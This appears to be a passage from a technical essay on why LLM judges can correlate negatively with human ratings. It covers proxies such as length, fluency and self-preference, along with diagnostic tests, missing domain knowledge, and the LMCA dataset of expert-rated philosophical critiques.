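If a judge can't detect the quality it is grading and doesn't respond to any other feature of the answers, its scores will have close to zero correlation with human scores in a large sample. A clearly negative correlation needs a systematic cause. One possibility is that the judge rewards a proxy for quality, such as length or polish, and the weaker answers happen to have more of it.

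### How a proxy reverses a ranking

Put the judge's score $J$, the quality $Q$ and the proxy $P$ on scales with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that

$$J = aQ + bP + e$$

Here $a$ is the weight the judge gives to quality, $b$ is the weight it gives to the proxy, and $e$ is noise unrelated to either. On these scales a correlation is just the average product of two variables, so we can multiply both sides by $Q$ and take averages. $Q^2$ averages 1, $PQ$ averages $r$ (the correlation between proxy and quality) and $eQ$ averages 0. That leaves

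$$\text{corr}(J,Q)=a+br$$

If $a=0.1$, $b=0.6$ and $r=-0.4$, the correlation is $0.1-0.24=-0.14$. When $b$ is positive, the correlation is negative exactly when $r<-a/b$, which is about −0.17 for this judge.

This judge has a little skill, because $a$ is above zero. In a test set where $r$ was +0.4, the same weights would give a correlation of +0.34. A good result on general chat therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on a different set of answers.

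The formula also limits how much a proxy can explain. Unless $a$ is negative, the judge's correlation with quality can't be lower than $r$, the correlation a judge would get by scoring the proxy alone. If a judge correlates with human labels at −0.5 and answer length correlates with them at −0.2, length alone doesn't explain the judge's result. A negative $a$ would mean the judge's standard is the opposite of the human one, for example if it rewards ambition where people reward caution.

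### How polish becomes a sign of weak content

Good writing and good content usually go together, so a negative $r$ needs an explanation too. The cause is often selection. Suppose a team keeps only drafts that look plausible, where plausibility is the sum of quality and polish. A draft with weak content then needs more polish to be kept than a draft with strong content. The table shows how this selection affects the judge with weights of 0.1 and 0.6, assuming quality and polish are unrelated and normally distributed beforehand.

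| Drafts kept | Polish with quality ($r$) | Judge with quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | +0.10 |
| Most plausible 90% | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| Most plausible half | −0.47 | −0.16 |
| Most plausible tenth | −0.71 | −0.28 |

The judge took no part in choosing these drafts, so a team can't rule out this problem by checking that the judge's scores weren't used as a filter. Any screening for plausibility is enough to cause it, including a model discarding its own weaker drafts, as in TASTE.

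A judge's accuracy also depends on the mix of easy and misleading pairs. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges of answers about images, which tend to pick the more informative answer even when it is wrong. The more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the original pairs, and accuracy was above 65%. Raising that share to 50% lowered accuracy to slightly above chance. If we take the two accuracies as 65% and 52%, the judge was right on about 88% of easy pairs and 16% of misleading ones. With 70% misleading pairs, the same judge would score about 38%.

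### Length

Length is the most familiar proxy for quality. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, when annotators called a pair a tie but the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. People often prefer longer answers too, so the useful figure is the difference between the judge's preference for length and theirs. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them by about 2 points less.

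Some of a judge's preference for longer answers is reasonable, because a longer answer may contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues split a judge's preference into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which does.

Padding an answer with filler is a cleaner test of length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with 50 answers and measured a preference for the padded version of +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. The two negative figures could easily be due to chance. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges on MT-Bench, but they used one rubric and warn against generalising. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), stronger judges have less length bias, but still some.

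Reward models can have opposite length biases on the same questions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) paired correct and incorrect answers to school maths problems, with the correct answer in either a short or a long version. A DeBERTa reward model chose the correct answer 83.7% of the time when it was long and 49.5% when it was short. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose it 56.2% of the time when it was long and 81.2% when it was short.

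The direction of the length bias also changes between tasks. In translation, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, lengthened professional translations, which they treated as error-free, from one passage to five, one passage at a time. Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points out of 100, depending on the language. A likely reason is that the judge deducted points for errors, and more text gave it more chances to flag one. The longer texts also had longer sources, so this result mainly applies to comparisons between different prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared shorter and longer translations of the same source only with trained metrics, not LLM judges.

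*Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found that the correlation between answer length and score on polymer design questions changed sign depending on which model wrote the answers, so a team has to measure the effect of length on its own task. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that overall accuracy or correlation can hide differences between judges.

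### Fluent and familiar text

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Perplexity summarises how surprising the model finds the whole text:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens, and $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of token $t$ given everything before it. Smooth, conventional prose has low perplexity.

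*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether perplexity alone could replace a judge's score. It scored each answer in eight human-rated datasets in two ways, by the answer's perplexity and by prompting a model for a grade. The table gives the Pearson correlations with the human ratings, averaged over models except in the last row.

| Criterion | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Full rubric |
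|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.731 | 0.256 | 0.341 |
| Fluency | 0.430 | 0.310 | 0.312 |
| Naturalness | 0.274 | 0.454 | 0.466 |
| Groundedness (Llama 3 70B) | 0.084 | 0.301 | 0.301 |

Murugadoss and colleagues report that perplexity, which involves no grading instructions, tracked human ratings of readability and fluency better on average than the judges' scores did. If anything, the averages favour prompting, because they include GPT-4, the best judge, for prompting but not for perplexity. Across all criteria, perplexity did better than prompting with the full rubric for Mistral and Prometheus-2, but not for the two Llama 3 models or Phi-3.

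These results don't show that prompted judges rely on perplexity, but they do show why a judge that did would perform well on fluency and poorly on groundedness, which requires checking an answer against its source. Its correlation with human labels on groundedness would be near zero, and would turn negative only if the more fluent answers in the test set tended to be less grounded. Karp and colleagues saw a similar split in the Polish law exam, where GPT-4o's marks for style and language were close to the committee's but its marks for legal substance were not.

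### Self-preference

Self-preference fits the same formula if $P$ is 1 for answers by the judge's own model and 0 for the rest. Self-preference lowers the correlation when that model writes worse answers than the others, as the physicians thought GPT-5.5 did. It matters much less to a developer choosing between drafts from a single model, because $P$ is then the same for every draft.

The gap between the scores a judge gives its own answers and those it gives others' is a poor test of self-preference, since its own answers may really be better or worse. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw gaps for ten judges ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

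Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as the control. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators and the same nine models scored every answer on six dimensions. Leaving out the adjustments for dimension and overall level, their regression is

$$J = \delta + \beta H + \gamma\,\text{own} + \lambda\,\text{family} + \text{error}$$

The term $\delta$ is the judge's general leniency, and $\beta$ is how closely it follows the human score $H$. The self-preference estimate $\gamma$ is the extra score the judge gives its own answer over another model's answer with the same human score. Similarly, $\lambda$ is the extra score it gives answers from other models in its family.

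Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the GPT models had a positive $\gamma$, meaning they scored their own answers higher than the human scores warranted. Two older Claude models had a $\gamma$ near zero, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than warranted. Claude and GPT judges also favoured models from their own families. These effects were small, around 0.02 when most average scores were between 0.90 and 1. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so the bias could decide which of the two ranked first.

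Noisy human scores could produce part of this effect, because controlling for a noisy $H$ removes only some of the real difference in quality between models and leaves the rest in $\gamma$. That remainder is roughly $\beta(1-R)\Delta$, where $R$ is the reliability of the human scores and $\Delta$ is how much better the judge's own model really is. The annotators' average $\alpha$ was 0.28, which makes $R$ about 0.54 for the mean of three annotators' scores. If $\beta$ were 0.8 and $\Delta$ were 0.05, the remainder would be about 0.018, nearly the whole effect.

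That would also help explain why a strong model like GPT-4o seems to favour itself and a weak one like Llama 3 8B seems to do the opposite. But it doesn't explain the positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the weaker models. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues removed the two weakest models, the estimates shrank slightly but remained significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### First test: regression on human scores and proxies

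A team that already has human scores can estimate $a$ and $b$ without collecting anything new. As with the within-prompt correlation, it should first subtract each prompt's average. With a single proxy, three correlations are enough:

$$a=\frac{r_{JH}-r_{JP}\,r_{PH}}{1-r_{PH}^2}\qquad b=\frac{r_{JP}-r_{JH}\,r_{PH}}{1-r_{PH}^2}$$

For the judge in the first example, $r_{JH}=-0.14$, $r_{PH}=-0.4$ and $r_{JP}=0.56$. The formulas give $a=0.1$ and $b=0.6$, so the proxy accounts for the negative sign. If the labels had a reliability of only 0.5, the estimates would be about 0.06 and 0.58, and the diagnosis would be the same. With several proxies, ordinary multiple regression gives the equivalent estimates.

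If $a$ stays clearly negative with the proxies in the regression, the cause is something else, perhaps a proxy nobody has measured. If $b$ is close to zero, the judge isn't rewarding that proxy, even if the judge's scores correlate with it. For example, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the link almost disappeared once human scores were in the regression.

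A common shortcut, correlating the proxy with the judge's score minus the human score, can mislead. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, did this for 45 solutions and found a correlation of −0.54 with BLEU, a measure of how many phrases a solution shares with the reference solution. *BenGER* takes this as evidence that the judge rewards overlap less than people do. But BLEU also correlated at +0.70 with the human grades, so subtracting those grades would produce a negative correlation even if the judge scored at random.

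A proxy such as length can also have a detectable effect that hardly matters. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tests answers to questions about software, answer length correlated at 0.179 with the difference between the judges' scores and people's scores ($p=0.006$). Length explained only about 3% of the variation in that difference, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92 or more for short, medium and long answers.

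Regression can't show that the judge responds to the proxy itself. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) had six judges mark answers to 24 Taiwanese exam questions. Among answers to the same question, length and score correlated at +0.60 to +0.74. Yet Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's and had almost the same average score, 0.875 against 0.868. Lin concludes that longer answers scored higher because they covered more of the rubric. This is plausible, but no human marked the answers, so a small reward for length could have made up for slightly worse content.

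### Second test: rewriting the answers

A team can find out what affects the judge's scores by changing an answer's style and content separately and having the judge score every version.

| Version | Judge that grades content | Judge that rewards polish |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, plainer wording | No change | Lower score |
| Same content, more polish or padding | No change | Higher score |
| Weaker content, same polish | Lower score | No change |

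If a judge's score doesn't change in any of the three cases, polish doesn't affect it, but the judge can't recognise weak content either. This suggests that the judge lacks the knowledge to grade the dimension.

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 600 research ideas taken from papers. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 15 versions of each idea, some verbose, overconfident or full of grand claims, and others with the substance removed. Style affected clarity scores most, which is partly legitimate because clarity is a quality of the writing. It also had a large effect on feasibility scores, which shouldn't depend on the wording.

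The hardest comparison paired a plainly written idea with a hollow one written persuasively. Four general-purpose judges scored the plain idea higher 55% of the time on average. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B did so 94% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 1%. The 1% doesn't prove that Llama scored the hollow ideas higher, because Ji and colleagues count ties as losses. Another judge, OpenReviewer, got 0% in one setting and its scores barely changed with style, probably because it gave nearly every idea the same score. Showing that a judge consistently scores hollow ideas higher requires separate counts of wins, losses and ties.

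Their measure of style sensitivity has a similar weakness. Its formula simplifies to the average absolute difference between the scores of a styled version and a neutral paraphrase, so random variation in the judge's scores raises it, and it doesn't show whether the judge favors or penalizes the style. It is better to average the signed differences, and to score an unchanged answer twice to see how much the scores vary anyway. The paraphrase is still a good comparison, because the same model wrote both versions. Comparing a rewrite with the original would mix the effect of style with any preference for the rewriting model's prose.

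People have to check that style-only rewrites keep the substance and quality of the original. In the study, annotators found that 92.5% of 240 such rewrites kept the substance. For the most heavily hyped versions, they found that 87.5% kept the substance and only 82.5% kept the same quality, so the judge may have been right to change some of those scores.

The rewriting instructions also affect how well a test isolates length. The prompt in *One Bias After Another* asks for more explanation and context, which may improve an answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) asks only for redundant sentences and forbids new information, so it isolates length better. Shortening is riskier because it can remove content. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reversed which of two answers was longer and asked annotators to judge them again, but acknowledges that this can't fully separate length from substance.

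Testing for these biases requires changing the answers and checking whether the judge's verdicts change, because its explanations may not mention what influenced it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labelling an answer with a recent date made judges more likely to choose it, but their explanations rarely mentioned the date.

### Third test: swapping in another judge

The last test keeps the answers and replaces the judge with one from another model family. The comparison has to be between judges scoring the same answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show what goes wrong otherwise. They had four families of open models judge one another's answers in pairs, and measured how often each judge favoured each family:

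| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 |

Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral. That measure correlated at 0.95 with how good each family's answers were. Comparing different judges on the same answers, as in the table, gives Qwen and Yi the same own-family bonus of 7.6 points.

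Familiarity seems to be a large part of the reason judges favor their own family's answers. The judges gave each token in those answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other families' answers. Adding this difference to the regression reduced the same-family effect by 61%. This links self-preference to the perplexity results, though Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity caused that share of the effect.

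Newer models also favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight 2026 models answer the 620 physicians' questions from the clinical study by Feng and colleagues and rank all eight answers to each. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. This figure slightly overstates how far a judge raises its own answer, because the other judges also move their own answers up, which pushes this one down. If all eight do this equally, each raises its own answer by about 1.07 positions. Telling the judges which model had written each answer made the effect slightly smaller, so hiding the names does not remove it.

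The swap alone can't show that the judge favors its own style, because a model that is wrong about a drug will recommend it when answering and then approve of the recommendation when judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a baseline that uses questions the judge gets wrong. Researchers compare how strongly the judge favors its own wrong answer with how strongly it favors a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and count only the excess as self-preference.

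General leniency can also look like self-preference. In the exam study, judges from the GPT-5.6 Luna family scored Luna's answers 0.013 higher than Claude Sonnet 5 judges did, but they also scored Sonnet's answers 0.022 higher, so they were more lenient toward both.

If the negative correlation disappears with the new judge, and the scores that changed most were for answers from the first judge's own model family, self-preference is the likely cause. If scores changed across all the answers, the first judge probably had some other bias, such as one toward longer answers. If judges from several families all give a negative correlation on the same answers, self-preference can't be the main reason. The judges may all be relying on the same proxy, which the rewriting test can reveal, or they may all lack the knowledge needed to score that dimension.

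## Testing whether the judge lacks the domain's concepts

If judges from several families all rank the answers wrongly, and changing the style of the answers makes little difference, the judges may lack the knowledge the task needs or fail to use it. The remedy depends on which problem a judge has. "Know" here means only that the model gives the right answer when asked directly. A judge may not know the facts, in which case it needs a correct answer to grade against. It may know the facts but not what experts in the field count as good work, in which case it needs guidance or graded examples from experts. Or it may know both but fail to use them when it grades, in which case it needs a procedure that makes it work through the problem before it gives a score.

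Plain ignorance only leaves a judge guessing, but a false belief can produce a negative correlation. Suppose each pair contains a right answer and a wrong answer, and the judge believes something false about the question. If a share $s$ of the wrong answers repeat the judge's own mistake, the judge picks those answers and guesses on the other pairs. Its accuracy and Kendall's $\tau$ are then

$$A=\frac{1-s}{2}\qquad \tau=2A-1=-s$$

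If 40% of the wrong answers repeat the judge's mistake, accuracy is 30% and $\tau$ is −0.4. Wrong answers are most likely to repeat the mistake when it is a widespread misconception, which the models that write the answers may share with the judge.

The other two problems can also reverse a ranking, as the previous section derived. The judge may reward what experts penalise, or it may rely on a proxy such as length instead of using its knowledge.

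### Three tests

| Test | Facts missing | Standards missing | Knowledge unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answers the question itself | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Judge explains the rubric's terms and applies them to simple cases | Often right | Wrong | Right |
| Judge grades with a correct reference answer | Agreement rises a lot | Little change | Agreement may rise |

For the first test, the judge answers the questions in the validation sample and experts mark its answers. The team then calculates agreement separately for the questions the judge got right and those it got wrong. Several attempts per question are better than one, since a model may answer the same question correctly only some of the time.

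A model can recite the definition of a term without applying the term as experts do, so asking the judge for a definition isn't enough. To find where their standards differ, a team can write a dozen one-line cases and ask both the experts and the judge whether each should raise or lower the score. For feasibility, the cases might include a study that needs 200 patients with a very rare disease and one that reuses data the lab already has.

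A reference answer may supply facts the judge lacked, or it may only prompt the judge to use what it already knew. Giving the judge its own answer as the reference can help distinguish the two. This adds no outside information, so if the judge then grades better, that suggests it wasn't using everything it knew.

### Questions the judge can and cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) combined the first and third tests. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, counting an answer as incorrect if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

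Five of the six models then acted as judges. In the pairwise test, each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer, and if a judge changed its choice when the order was swapped, its verdict counted as a tie. The judges had either no reference, their own answer as the reference, or the human-written reference. The table gives Cohen's $\kappa$ between the judges' verdicts and the human verdicts.

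| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
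| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a human reference, every judge did worse on the questions it had answered incorrectly. Providing a human reference eliminated most of that loss. We would expect this if the judges lacked facts, because once they had the right answer, they could usually tell which response matched it.

Phi 4's −0.08 is the only negative figure, and its margin of error is about ±0.09, so the judge may have been guessing. The other judges' figures stayed above zero even on questions they had failed, perhaps because recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. The strict marking may also have contributed, because a judge could fail a question through one slip in a long calculation and still know most of what it needed.

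Some results also suggest that judges may not use all the relevant knowledge they have when grading. On questions the judge had answered correctly, giving it its own answer as a reference raised $\kappa$ from 0.78 to 0.86 for GPT-4o and from 0.67 to 0.88 for Phi 4. But some pairs probably included the judge's own answer, which would have been very easy to match to the reference. When the judges marked one answer at a time, $\kappa$ rose from 0.46 to 0.52 for GPT-4o but fell from 0.61 to 0.54 for Llama 3.3 70B.

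The reference has to be correct. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average $\kappa$ over the five judges was 0.69 with human references, 0.46 with no references, and 0.21 with references people had deliberately made wrong. Using GPT-4o's own answers as references, after experts had confirmed them, gave 0.61, so a team can save time by having experts check model-written references instead of writing new ones. The check is necessary because model-written references can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references supplied with the MT-Bench questions they used had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. A team using such references could easily mistake their errors for a lack of knowledge in the judge.

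Experts could mark the answers to all these questions as right or wrong, so a reference answer contained nearly everything a judge needed. A hard dimension such as feasibility allows many good answers, so a judge can be given one as a reference and still fail to identify what makes another good.

### When experts and the judge mean different things

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, studied advice on diet and mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answered 25 requests in each field. Ten registered dietitians chose the better answer to each diet request, ten clinical psychologists did so for mental health, and GPT-4 judged both fields. The researchers also tested GPT-4 with an expert persona, a prompt telling it to act as a dietitian or psychologist. Later, they asked ten lay people per field for their overall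 preferences.

| GPT-4's agreement on overall preference | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| With experts, ordinary prompt | 64% | 60% |
| With experts, expert persona | 68% | 64% |
| With lay people, ordinary prompt | 80% | 80% |
| With lay people, expert persona | 76% | 76% |

Experts agreed with each other 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health. The judge's figures are all multiples of 4%, so they seem to compare the judge with one combined expert verdict per request. If so, the comparison makes the judge look better than it should, because two experts who agree 75% of the time would each match the majority of a large group about 85% of the time, if all the requests were equally difficult.

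An expert persona adds no facts, so a real gain from it would suggest that the judge had knowledge it wasn't using. The gain here was four points, or one more request out of 25 in each field, which could easily be chance. The results for separate dimensions are even weaker evidence, because each dimension had only about ten questions. With the persona, agreement on clarity in mental health fell from 70% to 40%, a change of about three questions.

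Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed more with lay people than with experts because of how its developers trained it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback tunes a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, and most of those raters are not specialists. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the study can't confirm it. GPT-4 and the lay raters may have agreed because both lacked clinical knowledge, or because both favoured detailed answers. A better test would compare the same model before and after preference tuning, or compare one version tuned on expert preferences with another tuned on lay preferences. The difference in agreement is also less certain than the reported p-value (below 0.0001) implies. If there was one verdict per request, GPT-4 agreed with lay people on 40 of 50 requests and with experts on 31, and a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.05.

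The written explanations are more informative about the cause. GPT-4 often treated the more detailed answer as the clearer one, while the experts wanted answers that a client could take in. One psychologist preferred a short answer because too much information might cause unnecessary worry. GPT-4 and the experts seem to apply different standards, and telling the judge what experts mean by "clear" might reduce the difference.

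The experts also objected to harmful advice that GPT-4 tended to miss. One psychologist strongly criticised an answer that told someone what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 might well have recognised this as bad practice if asked directly, but nobody asked it, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-4 lacked the knowledge or didn't use it.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long research reports, addresses standards and facts separately. Its judges grade every report with the same 101 rubric items, which specify what to look at. For each of the 50 tasks, a specialist also wrote guidance on what an adequate report should contain, in statements that a judge can check against the text, and a second specialist reviewed the guidance. The guidance is there because even a judge with a precise rubric may miss a logical leap or a misinterpretation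 that a specialist would notice.

A more detailed rubric could even lower agreement with experts, because it replaces one general impression with many specific questions that the judge may be unable to answer. To find out whether missing knowledge is the problem, a team can run the judge with the rubric items alone, with the guidance alone, with both and with neither. If only the guidance helps, the judge probably lacked knowledge of the subject. The test doesn't fully isolate missing knowledge, because the guidance also shows which facts the experts consider important. Specialists also have to write new guidance for every task, which is expensive.

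### Conceptual arguments

Some fields have no reference answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the true answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory is an example. A team can't test a judge by having it answer such a question, because nobody can check whether its answer is correct.

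*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of arguments rated by experts, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). People who disagree about a position can still agree about the quality of an argument. For example, two philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare is nearly irrelevant to a version of the theory restricted to finite cases. The dataset pairs short or long texts that defend a position with critiques of them, on topics including ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and AI safety. The current version has 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings.

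Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How important the criticised point is to the position |
| Strength | How successfully the critique attacks that point |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique claims is true |
| Clarity | How unambiguous the critique is after careful reading |
| Dead weight | How much of it has nothing to do with criticising the position |
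| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | The general quality of the critique |

A high score for dead weight is bad, so that scale runs in the opposite direction from most of the others.

#### A critique that fooled a judge

One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

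One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise is only about what somebody believes. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better critique is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same experts gave that one overall scores between 0.95 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique a score of 0.9. Its explanation included the fact that the first premise describes a belief, which refutes the critique, but the model accepted the critique anyway. It seems to have had the relevant knowledge but not used it. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that adding examples to the prompt can make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures.

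In their tests of ten models with and without a "thinking" mode, extra reasoning by itself made only small differences, which went in both directions. They suspect that developers train this mode mainly on maths and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that the benefits don't carry over to philosophy.

#### Disagreement on one dimension

A judge can show low agreement on a single dimension even when it has the concept. Four experts rated a critique of approval voting, a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. One gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products of each expert's two scores are close, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both experts gave an overall score of 0.35. They agreed on how much damage the critique did but divided it differently between centrality and strength.

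This happens often, because centrality and strength depend on what a reader takes the critique's conclusion to be. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise against using either score alone and multiply the two together. If a team computed a correlation for centrality alone, it might be close to zero or negative even though the judge assessed the critiques much as the experts did.

#### How well models score

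The research group Epoch AI reports each model's LMCA score as the Pearson correlation between its overall ratings and the average expert ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the human ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. The score doesn't use the other six dimensions, so it can't show which of them a judge rates inaccurately.

LMCA also makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The rest comes from a test of whether a model's opinions are logically consistent and a set of decision theory questions, at 20% each. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 out of 100. Perfect scores on the other two tests would contribute 40 points, so its LMCA score must have been at least

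$$\frac{73.6-40}{0.6}=56$$

The top LMCA scores were still well below 85. The correlation for Opus 5 was therefore positive, between 0.56 and 0.85. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, used LMCA in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. In METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

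The LMCA score pools critiques of different positions into one correlation, and a judge could also raise its score by recognising who wrote a critique. In the 2025 version, models wrote about half of the critiques, and these were disproportionately weak, while the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong. Suppose model-written critiques averaged 0.20, the others averaged 0.45, and the standard deviation of all the scores was 0.35. A judge that gave one score to every model-written critique and a higher score to every other critique would reach a correlation of about 0.36 without assessing any arguments.

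The 2025 paper used a measure that compares only critiques of the same position. If the judge puts two critiques in the wrong order, its error is the difference between their human scores. A tie counts as half that difference, and the right order counts as zero. The measure averages these errors within each position and then over all positions. Random ratings had an average error of 0.173, so a judge that put every pair in the wrong order would have had an error of about 0.346. GPT-5, the best of the 42 models, had an error of 0.080, which means it got about 23% of the comparisons wrong, weighted by the difference in human scores.

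The two worst models, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, had errors of 0.173 and 0.174, the same as random ratings. So even the weakest judges did not clearly rank critiques backwards. On TASTE, several strong models came close to chance. The difference may be because a judge can check a critique against the text it criticises, while the value of a research proposal depends on what happens later.

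The experts' agreement with each other suggests how much room was left for improvement. On a different error measure, which combines all seven dimensions, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings of 209 critiques differed from Emery Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average. For GPT-5 the figure was 0.208. The gold labels could slightly inflate a judge's results, because Cooper, who rated nearly every critique, rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the best LLM judges. The dataset keeps her original ratings, so other researchers can measure the effect.

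### A judge trained on the experts' ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an attempt to improve a judge with these ratings. The judge was Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model. Instead of writing out its reasoning, it had to answer with one digit from 0 to 9. The researchers read off the probability $p_k$ that the model gave to each digit $k$ and took the average:

$$\text{rating}=\sum_{k=0}^{9}k\,p_k$$

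The average rating, weighted by the model's probabilities, is the same every time and can fall between two whole numbers. Training moved the probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If training had rewarded only the correct average, the model could have received the full reward when rating a middling critique by splitting its probability between 0 and 9.

The researchers repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the data into training and test sets, using the same error measure as the 2025 paper. The trained judge did better than the original on the held-out critiques in all five. It closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one of the five divisions, they also trained for longer:

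| Error on held-out critiques | Before training | 3 passes through the data | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer training halved the error, even though it used 262 critiques and the shorter training used 343. This result comes from a single split of the data, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

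#### Where the improvement came from

Most of the improvement was on weak critiques, most of which were written by models. In one test set, the expert rated 100 critiques at 0.1 or lower. Before training, the judge gave the 58 model-written critiques an average of 0.72 and rated 29% of them at 0.9 or higher. It gave the 42 human-written critiques an average of 0.62 and rated 10% of them at 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of the 100 that high.

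The way the dataset was built may explain part of the original problem. The researchers added model-written critiques partly because LLM judges disagreed about them or rated them highly, so weak critiques that appeal to judges were more likely to be included. The same kind of selection can make polish a sign of weak content. In ordinary use, a judge might overrate such critiques less often.

The training could also have taught the judge the shortcut of giving low scores to anything that sounds like a model. To check this, the researchers tested both versions of the judge on rewritten critiques. The trained judge kept its advantage, and the rewording hardly changed its ratings. When the critiques were translated into Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the original in two of the five divisions after three passes. Longer training removed most of the difference between the languages in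 the one division where the researchers tried it.

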